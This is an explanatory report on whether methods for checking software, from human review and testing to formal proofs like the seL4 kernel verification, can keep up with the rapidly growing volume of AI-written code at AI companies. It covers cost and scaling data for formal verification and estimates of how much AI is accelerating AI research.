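# Can verification of AI-written code keep pace with automated AI research?

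## What does it mean to verify code, and to keep pace?

Software verification means finding out whether a program does what it should. Programmers read one another's code, run it on test cases, scan it with automatic tools and, more rarely, prove mathematically that it is correct. All of these methods provide assurance, which is justified confidence that code does what it should. The balance between writing and checking has shifted because AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, including code that trains and tests new models. In automated AI research, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and increasingly choose which ones to run.

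In a thesis for a research program at the British agency ARIA, Ammann (2026) wrote that the ability to verify software "has not kept pace" with AI agents that produce more of it in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. This claim is hard to assess because "verify" covers several different activities, and checking can keep up in one sense while falling behind in another.

### The methods and their costs

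In human review, someone reads a proposed change (a "pull request" on sites such as GitHub) before it joins the main program. Review takes the reader's time and produces an informed opinion. A good reviewer can notice things for which no tool has a rule, such as a change that solves the wrong problem. Review also spreads knowledge through a team and trains newcomers, as Agarwal, Miller and colleagues note from earlier research in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). But reviewers have limited attention, and large or scattered changes strain it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of review, as Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof assistant Lean, recalls in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Very large AI-written changes make review less reliable. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a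 report from an expert workshop, describes reviewers who tire, rely on the machine's output and miss the subtler faults.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing each output with the right answer. Choosing the inputs and working out the right answers takes more effort than running the tests. If there is an oracle, meaning a source of right answers such as an older version of the same program, a machine can make millions of comparisons unattended. A passed test directly shows only that the program was right on that input. If the same misunderstanding shaped both the code and its tests, the tests will pass even though the code is wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that AI agents can produce broad test suites that raise coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, while confirming wrong behavior.

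Fuzzing automates the choice of inputs. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes, so it uses a lot of computing time and little human time. It is good at generating inputs that nobody thought of. Without an oracle to check the outputs, though, it catches only visible failures such as crashes and misses wrong answers that the program returns normally.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, looking for patterns that often indicate faults. The scan itself takes little effort, but people have to sort the real problems from false alarms. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether that program has a given nontrivial property of behavior. An analyzer therefore has to raise false alarms, miss faults or sometimes give no answer. In *Broken by Default* (2026), a study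 of security flaws in AI-generated code, six industry tools together missed 97.8% of the vulnerabilities that an automatic solver had proved exploitable.

Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. Someone then proves that the program meets it for every input covered, and a computer checks the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, and this has traditionally taken a lot of expert time. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that proving one property of a payment system, that every accepted transaction can pay its fees, took four person-weeks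 by hand in July 2025, though the company would now expect it to take less than one with AI agents. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). A proof leaves no inputs untested, but it covers only the properties in the specification. It also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold, including the checker, the specification and the model of the language and hardware.

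These methods catch different problems, and a more rigorous one can miss errors that a less rigorous one catches. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) applied several of them to the same collection of C++ programs, some written by people and some by three language models. Sanitizers, which detect errors such as bad memory access while a program runs, reported errors in 9.3% of the AI programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. A formal checker called ESBMC reported violations in 56.9% of the AI programs on which it reached a verdict and 60.1% of the human ones. One static analyzer, clang-tidy, flagged human code roughly twice as often as AI code. Whether AI or human code looked worse therefore depended on the tool. The sanitizers could run on only 4,962 of the 8,918 programs, because the rest either did not compile or had no test input.

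### A function that passes its tests

The absolute value of a number is the number without its minus sign. In Java a programmer might write it like this:

```
static int abs(int x) {
    return x < 0 ? -x : x;
}
```

An absolute-value function returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. It passes ordinary tests: 5 gives 5, −5 gives 5, and 0 gives 0. The first two tests exercise both branches, so the tests have full coverage.

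The function is still wrong for one input, −2³¹. A Java `int` has 32 bits and so 2³² possible values. Half of them are negative, running from −2³¹ to −1. The other half includes zero, so the largest positive value is 2³¹ − 1. Since an `int` cannot hold 2³¹, negating −2³¹ wraps around to −2³¹ again. Java's built-in function returns the same result. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal to add a safer version, calls the behavior "surprising, but true" and easy to overlook.

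Now suppose someone tries to prove that the result is never negative. If x ≥ 0, the function returns x, which is not negative. If x < 0, the function returns −x, and the proof must show that −x ≥ 0. In ordinary arithmetic this follows immediately. In 32-bit arithmetic it follows only if −x fits into the format, which requires x ≥ −2³¹ + 1. But all we know about x at this point is that it is negative and at least −2³¹. If x is exactly −2³¹, the goal becomes −2³¹ ≥ 0, which is false, so the proof cannot be completed. This is the general mechanism de Moura has in mind in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, in which wrong assumptions show up as proof steps that nobody can complete.

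After the proof fails, the programmer still has to choose a repair, such as forbidding the input in the specification, throwing an error (as Java's newer `absExact` does) or returning a 64-bit number. In C, The Open Group's *abs* leaves the result undefined when the format cannot represent it, so a programmer cannot rely on the wrap-around. "Never negative" is also a weak specification, since a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it.

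Other methods could have caught this bug. Experienced testers try extreme values first, and Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative*, a static-analysis rule, warns about this exact case. But both depend on somebody having met the problem before. A test using a hundred million inputs drawn uniformly at random would have only about a 2.3% chance of including the bad one, and it would still have to check the sign of the result to catch the bug.

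This function can also be checked by brute force. It has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a modern computer can try them all in seconds or minutes. Heavier checks take longer. According to a comment in the source code of Rust, another programming language, an exhaustive run over all 32-bit floating-point values takes about an hour, and anything larger is infeasible. At the same rate, checking a function of one 64-bit input would take 2³² hours, or about 490,000 years. A function of two 64-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸ input pairs and would take roughly 9 × 10²⁴ years, too long even for a million machines. A proof by cases does not grow in this way because it follows the structure of the program, so the two-case argument above would look the same at 64 bits.

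### Finding a proof, checking it and stating the right thing

A finished formal proof spells out every step, and each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so checking the proof takes no insight. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking, and independent checkers can repeat it. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of these independent checkers can check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

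Much larger proofs have also been checked quickly. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and running to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though they still looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Six checkers later accepted a 76,000-line version in a five-hour run, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking can still require substantial computing resources. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, ran out of memory trying to compile Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and needed to borrow a 96-core machine, according to Xena's *…and the proof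 is checked in Lean* (2026).

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists, so a person or a program has to search for one. The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows the difference in effort. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that mathematicians were two months into checking Andrew Wiles's 1993 argument when a question exposed a serious gap, which took a year to repair. Claude's formal version started from a known proof and still took 11 days and about six billion tokens (the chunks of text a model produces). AI has changed who does the searching, but searching still takes more effort than checking. This report later considers how much AI has reduced that effort.

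The statement being proved can also be wrong. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that the computer accepts as well-formed but that is plainly false, because it lets all the numbers be zero. A person who knows the subject sees the slip at once, but the kernel only checks the proof against the statement, not against what the author meant. *Automation and Validation*, an essay on John D. Cook's site, says a person is far more likely to prove the wrong thing than a proof checker is to let an error through. This problem is usually worse for software than for famous mathematics. Experts carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis ahead of any proof, but most programs have no precise specification.

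### Three senses of keeping pace

In the most literal sense, keeping pace is a matter of throughput, the amount of code checked per day compared with the amount written. The software researcher Martin Monperrus writes that a competent developer produces a few hundred careful lines a day, which a reviewer can follow, while a language model generates as many in seconds. Throughput is easy to measure, but reviewers can keep it high by checking carelessly, because a glance and a close reading both count as a check.

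A different measure is checking's share of total development cost, which can mislead in the other direction. For example, a project might spend 70 on writing code and 30 on checking it. If AI cuts the writing cost to 7 and the checking cost stays the same, checking's share rises from 30% to 81%, even though the project costs 63% less and is no less safe. A manager can use a rising share to see where to save next, but the rise alone doesn't show that checking has failed.

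What most people care about in the end is risk: whether escaped defects, the ones that pass every check and reach use, stay level as volume rises. A rough formula helps:

escaped defects = V × d × (1 − c)

Here V is the volume of code in thousands of lines, d is the number of defects per thousand lines before checking, and c is the share of defects that the checks catch. With V = 100, d = 10 and c = 90%, a hundred defects escape. If V grows tenfold and d stays the same, checking every line as well as before lets a thousand defects escape, and c has to rise to 99% to keep the number at a hundred. The formula counts all defects equally, though some do less harm than others. A team that leaves throwaway scripts unchecked, for example, may fall far behind on throughput without adding much risk.

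### Waiting for checks, or skipping them

When checking falls behind, work may wait for the checks, which makes verification a bottleneck on speed. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a proposal for how engineers should adapt, describes this situation when it calls verification "the new rate-limiting activity" in development. Alternatively, people may skip the checks or do them superficially, so that work continues at full speed with less assurance, which makes verification a bottleneck on safety. Skipped checks are harder to notice than a queue because they may cause no problems for months.

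Monperrus expects the first condition to decay into the second as reviewers burn out, check less carefully, and eventually approve code without really reviewing it. Some teams have dropped human review deliberately. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) discusses StrongDM, a security software company whose engineers described a process in which agents write, test and ship code that no human reads. People there still design the specifications and curate the test scenarios, so the safety of the process depends on how good those tests are.

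Evidence from public GitHub projects suggests that the decay is not inevitable. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. However, 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, against 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

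## How fast is AI-written code growing at AI companies?

The best-documented growth in AI-written code is at Anthropic, and the rate there may not hold for OpenAI or Google. The main source, *When AI builds itself*, published by the company's Anthropic Institute in June 2026, reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase by May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

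The 80% figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically by other software. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's October share prospectus, also has the 90% figure in its headline.

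The volume of new code matters more for checking than the share written by AI, because AI could write 80% of a codebase that grows no faster than before. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked for longer on its own. A company with the same eightfold increase that also doubled its number of engineers would merge sixteen times as much code.

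Checks that used to catch 90% of defects would have to catch 98.75% to offset an eightfold rise in code per engineer, according to the earlier formula for escaped defects.

The volume of code is also growing outside the AI companies. GitHub received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

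### Lines of code and the work of checking them

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If an AI uses 200 lines where a person would have used 100, the line count doubles but the program does no more. Coding is also only part of an engineer's job. Some of the new code does useful work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years.

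Anthropic's own staff estimated a gain of less than eightfold. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns in a post about its own survey on AI use that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

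Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what eight times as much code would imply for research output (Kwa 2026). If each line is as good and as compact as a line written before 2025, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. That condition is very uncertain, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

For verification, though, lines of code may be a better measure than productivity. A reviewer has to read all 200 lines of a wordy program, even if 100 lines could do the same job. So the amount of code to review may have grown closer to eightfold than fourfold. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck, although an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge.

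Some work needs very little human reading. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

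These numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative. The setup also suits an AI unusually well, because people set the goal and the checks in advance, and Claude could discard bad versions without anyone reading them. If the checks missed something, a fast program that was subtly wrong would still get a good score.

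### Two large rewrites

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. According to the Russian news report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), he translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. The change added more than a million lines, or over 90,000 a day. Sumner estimated that the translation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and would have taken three developers about a year by hand.

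Nobody could have read that much code closely in the time available. At 2,000 lines a day, a reviewer would need 500 working days to read a million lines. Instead, one AI agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The team also checked the new version against Bun's large set of existing tests, and it passed all of them on six platforms before the team merged it. The team nevertheless found 19 regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), which it says it has fixed.

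Better checking was one reason for the rewrite from Zig to Rust. Bun (2026) explains that in Zig, programmers had to review every memory allocation meticulously, and that mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler catches some of these mistakes automatically, so the team used cheap code generation to replace some human review with a mechanical check. However, about 4% of the new code, some 27,000 lines, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot give its usual guarantees.

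Translating the code was faster than releasing it. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that by July 27 there had been no new stable release for 11 weeks. Over 18 days in July, the number of open pull requests from the project's bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later counted more than 5,000 open pull requests in all and listed missed release dates. Both writers are critics of the project, and some open pull requests may be duplicates or abandoned rather than waiting for review. Claude Code was already running on the Rust version, so some users were depending on the new code before its stable release.

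The second example is GitHub's rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the rebuild produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, or roughly 7,500 lines a day. One engineer drove most of the work, with support from a team.

### What people do instead of reading

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes automation as a series of steps in which people move from reading code to improving the instructions and checks they give the AI. Someone who found a fault would add a test or an instruction so that the AI stops making that kind of mistake, rather than just correcting the line. This scales much better because one good check applies to every later change. But somebody still has to notice the fault first, which gets harder as people read less of the code.

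Sumner said that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude", whereas six months earlier most came from people prompting Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Some of the people involved find the change disorienting. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

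### How much faster is AI research itself?

Writing more code does not necessarily make AI models improve faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR also saw benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

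METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

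Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether verification was slowing the company down.

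Doubling the pace of AI progress probably requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor.

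Cotra's range at this stage is about 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the current figure to perhaps 10 times. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. If these numbers are even roughly right, the flow of work that needs checking has grown by far more than the twofold rise in progress.

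### Anthropic's threshold and a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" two years' worth of baseline progress in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and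 METR leaned against that view.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic also said that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. If it is late to notice another acceleration, it may also be late to expand its verification of AI-written code.

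The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions the same day, largely because of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) estimates that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November 2026. The group now forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group published quickly and warns of possible modeling errors, but doubts that any would change the main conclusions.

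## What did formal verification cost before AI, and how did the cost grow with size?

Before AI systems could write proofs, formal verification meant paying a few specialists for several years. The best records of that cost come from seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team at the Australian research institute NICTA verified between 2005 and 2009. The team later studied its records to see how the time was spent. There is little else to compare it with. *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) still describes fully verified projects as rare in industry.

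### What the seL4 team proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do almost any damage. A microkernel like seL4 keeps only what has to run with that control and moves everything else, such as device drivers, into ordinary programs. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the team verified 7,500 lines of the C and left out 1,200 lines of start-up code.

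The team proved functional correctness, which means that the code does what its specification says. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel, which differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, the part that decides which task runs next. As *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (2010) explains, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any task that is ready to run, or an idle task. A second, executable specification has the scheduler choose by searching a set of queues in order of priority. The C code does the same thing with pointers and arrays. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, the team proved that the executable specification never does anything the abstract one rules out, and then that the C code never does anything the executable one rules out. Together, the two proofs hold for anything that programs running on the kernel might do,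 including malicious behavior.

The kernel therefore has no buffer overflows, never follows a null pointer and always returns from a call. But the team had to assume that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct. A later proof, which took about two more person-years, removed the need to trust the compiler.

Much of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, every task in the ready queue must be able to run. Invariants take a lot of work to prove because the proof has to show that no kernel operation breaks them. For the ready-queue invariant, that includes operations unrelated to scheduling. The team proved about 80 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first of the two proof steps.

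Verification also found 144 bugs in the C code, beyond the 16 already found by testing and student projects. Many of the 144 were simple typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification. Slides from NICTA (2010) give a total of 460, including bugs in the design and the specification.

### Why the published totals differ

Quoted figures for seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years, mostly because they count different things. The last row of this table comes from Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010), and the other rows come from *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014).

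| Person-years | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- |
| 2.2 | Designing, writing and testing the kernel |
| 11 | Proofs specific to seL4: 8 for the first step and 3 for the second |
| 20.5 | Those proofs, plus 0.5 for the formal specifications and 9 for reusable tools and libraries |
| 22.7 | The kernel and all of the above |
| 25 | Every part of the project, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped |

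Klein's 2010 paper also gives about 12 for verifying the kernel itself, which is probably the 11 plus the specifications, rounded up. In a 2015 message to the seL4 mailing list, team member Toby Murray recommended the 2014 figures over the often-quoted 25 (Toby, 2015). Even the 2014 figures are mostly rough estimates, because the team counted hours weekly only for some of the later proofs.

The proof's size is usually given as 200,000 lines of Isabelle, but that figure includes libraries and proofs that a tool generated automatically. Gernot Heiser, who led the research group, writes in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that about 165,000 of those lines were hand-written.

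The costs in dollars are less consistent. Klein and colleagues (2014) put the cost at $362 per line of code for the full 22.7 person-years. Four years earlier, Klein had given a figure of just under $350 per line for only the 12 person-years of kernel verification, and $700 per line for all 25 person-years. The $350 and $362 figures are similar only by coincidence. They cover different amounts of work and imply different rates, roughly $240,000 per person-year for the earlier figure and about $139,000 for the later one.

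The team expected a second kernel to take much less work, because the tools and libraries already existed. It estimated six person-years for the proof and two for the kernel, or $127 per line at the 2014 price. A standard estimating tool put writing seL4 conventionally, with no special assurance, at four person-years. A second verified kernel would therefore take about twice as much work as ordinary development, while the first took nearly six times as much. This difference probably explains why Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017), describe verification as about five times as expensive as good ordinary engineering, while the 2014 paper gives a factor of two. The factor of two is a forecast by the people who built the first kernel, and it assumes that the same experienced team would do the work again.

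The usual comparison is with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. The rule of thumb for its second-highest level, EAL6, was $1,000 per line. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser traces this number to an estimate by the software company Green Hills for designing, building, evaluating and certifying its own microkernel. By this measure, seL4 cost about a third as much and had a stronger guarantee, because EAL6 does not require a proof about the code itself. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", since certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security rather than everything a program does. Still, the comparison suggests that proof was already competitive where customers were paying for very high assurance, though it was far too expensive for everything else.

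### Other verified systems

CompCert, a C compiler that became a commercial product, has a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. The HACL* and EverCrypt libraries contain cryptographic code proven to handle memory safely and compute the right results. The closest comparisons with seL4 on cost are an earlier kernel, a pair of distributed systems and part of a file system.

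| Project | What the team proved | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UCLA Secure Unix (late 1970s) | That a kernel follows its specification, but with only 20% of the code proofs finished | 5 |
| seL4 (2009) | That the C code follows its specification | 20.5, including 9 for tools |
| seL4 security proofs (to 2012) | That programs cannot change or read data without permission | 4.1, on top of the earlier proof |
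| IronFleet (2015) | That two distributed systems give correct results and keep making progress | 3.7, including the method and both systems |
| BilbyFs (2016) | That two file-system operations follow their specification | About 0.3, for 500 lines |

*IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2015) verified a library that keeps copies of a service in step across several machines and a store that spreads its data over many machines. The person-year figure comes from a summary of the paper on a computer science blog. The blogger wished the team had separated the effort of inventing the method from the effort of using it. The same problem affects seL4, where almost half of the effort went into tools.

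The security proofs for seL4 took relatively little work because the main proof had already shown that the code follows the abstract specification. The team could prove many security properties about the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and those properties would also hold for the code. Proving that programs cannot change data without permission took 7.4 person-months. The team estimated that working directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

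The table shows that a few skilled people could verify a small, important program in a few years, but not whether a program ten times the size would need ten times the work. It also can't be used to rank the teams by efficiency, because they proved different things about different programs.

### How effort grows with size

The seL4 researchers ran three studies of how verification effort grows with size. The first compared the length of each kernel function with that of its formal specification and found that longer code had proportionally longer specifications. The second, *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples et al., 2014), used records from nine related projects and found that effort in person-weeks rose linearly with lines of proof, so a proof twice as long took about twice as much work.

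The third study matters most for large programs. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found that the size of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long.

This section uses "size" as *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) defines it. The size of a statement is the number of distinct concepts needed to state it, including the concepts in their definitions, and so on down. A short statement about "the kernel state" may therefore be very large. The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to prove the statement, including every supporting result from the same project. The study covered 15,018 statements and more than 215,000 lines of proof from six Isabelle projects, four of them parts of seL4.

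Matichuk's informal explanation is that proving *n* properties over *k* lines of code means considering each property at each line, which takes about *n × k* lines of proof. By this estimate, 20 properties over 1,000 lines need about 20,000 lines of proof. If the code and the number of properties both double, the proof quadruples to about 80,000 lines. This fits the experience with seL4, where the proof had to show that every kernel operation preserved every invariant.

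R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, initially ranged from 0.154 to 0.845 across the six projects. In the project with the lowest R², many statements mentioned large concepts that their proofs never used. After the researchers discounted unused concepts, R² rose to between 0.73 and 0.937.

That correction makes the pattern clearer but less useful for prediction, because nobody knows for certain which concepts a proof will use until it is finished. The thousands of data points also overlap, since a large result's proof includes the smaller results it depends on. The pattern does not hold for proofs in general, either. Klein and colleagues report that a wider study of about 200 entries in Isabelle's public archive found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, though software verification was especially common among the best fits.

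Together, the three studies suggest that total effort grows with roughly the square of a program's size. Longer code has a longer specification, a longer specification needs a disproportionately longer proof, and a longer proof takes more work. Klein and colleagues are cautious about combining these results because the studies measured slightly different things. For example, the first counted lines of specification, while the third counted concepts. The evidence for faster-than-linear growth in tightly connected code seems fairly good, because both data and a plausible mechanism support it, but the exact exponent for a whole program is much less certain.

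### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

A simpler way to compare projects is the proof-to-code ratio, which is lines of proof divided by lines of code, though Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* calls it "a meaningless metric". The ratio is about 19 to 1 for seL4, and about 6 to 1 and 5 to 1 for two later systems, SeKVM and Ironclad. By this measure, verification appears to have become three or four times more efficient.

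Heiser's example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. One could prove that the output has the same length as the input and is in increasing order, but a function that ignored its input and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every output number to appear in the input rules that out, but still allows the function to turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A complete specification must also require each number to appear equally often in both lists. Each added requirement makes the proof longer without changing the code. A low ratio of proof to code may therefore mean that the team worked efficiently or that it proved less.

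Heiser prefers to compare proof size with specification size, and expects proof size to grow with the square of specification size. seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 lines of proof, while SeKVM has 1,700 and 24,000. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long, so it should need about 8.3 times as much proof. It has 6.9 times as much, so SeKVM's apparent advantage disappears. Ironclad still needed less proof for the size of its specification, with 33,000 lines of proof for 3,500 of specification, as one would expect from a project that used automatic solvers for much of the work.

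Heiser has a stake in this argument, since seL4 has the worst ratio in the comparison. The comparison also covers only six systems, and one of them, CertiKOS, has far more proof than expected for its short specification. But the sorting example doesn't depend on the data, and it shows that the ratio alone cannot measure efficiency.

### What modular design can do

If the effort needed for a proof grows with the square of a program's size, dividing the program into independent parts greatly reduces the total. Each of ten equal parts takes a hundredth of the effort of the whole program, so all ten together take a tenth. More generally, a program of *N* lines in modules of *m* lines has *N/m* modules, each requiring effort proportional to *m²*, so the total is proportional to *N × m*. As long as the modules stay the same size, total effort grows only linearly as more are added.

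Real modules are never fully independent. Each one needs a specification that the others can rely on, and someone has to prove that the parts work together. Some programs can barely be divided into modules. Heiser doubts that modularity would greatly reduce the work of verifying seL4, because almost everything in a microkernel is connected to everything else. Klein expected modularity to help more with application programs.

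BilbyFs gives some support for this. Heiser's 2016 article reports that verifying its two operations took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser attributes the lower figure to the file system's modular design and to Cogent, a restricted programming language whose compiler generates C code together with a proof that the translation is correct. However, he warned against reading too much into a sample of only 500 lines, because effort grows faster than size. The file systems written in Cogent also used about twice as much processor time as the C versions.

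Another approach is to arrange a system so that most of it needs no proof. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two secret networks, one at a time, without letting information pass between them. Copies of Linux, each about a million lines of code, handle the traffic. Each copy can reach only one network, and a small program wipes it when the user switches. The device's security therefore depends only on the kernel and about 2,000 lines of other code, even if Linux is hostile.

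A similar design was tested on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Attackers given full control of a Linux system on board could not break out of it to affect the rest of the aircraft, according to Klein and colleagues. This isolation greatly reduces the amount of code that needs a proof, but it only limits the harm that unverified code can do to other parts of the system. An isolated Linux system can still crash or give wrong answers, which matters if the purpose of the whole system is to produce those answers.

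### Repairing proofs when code changes

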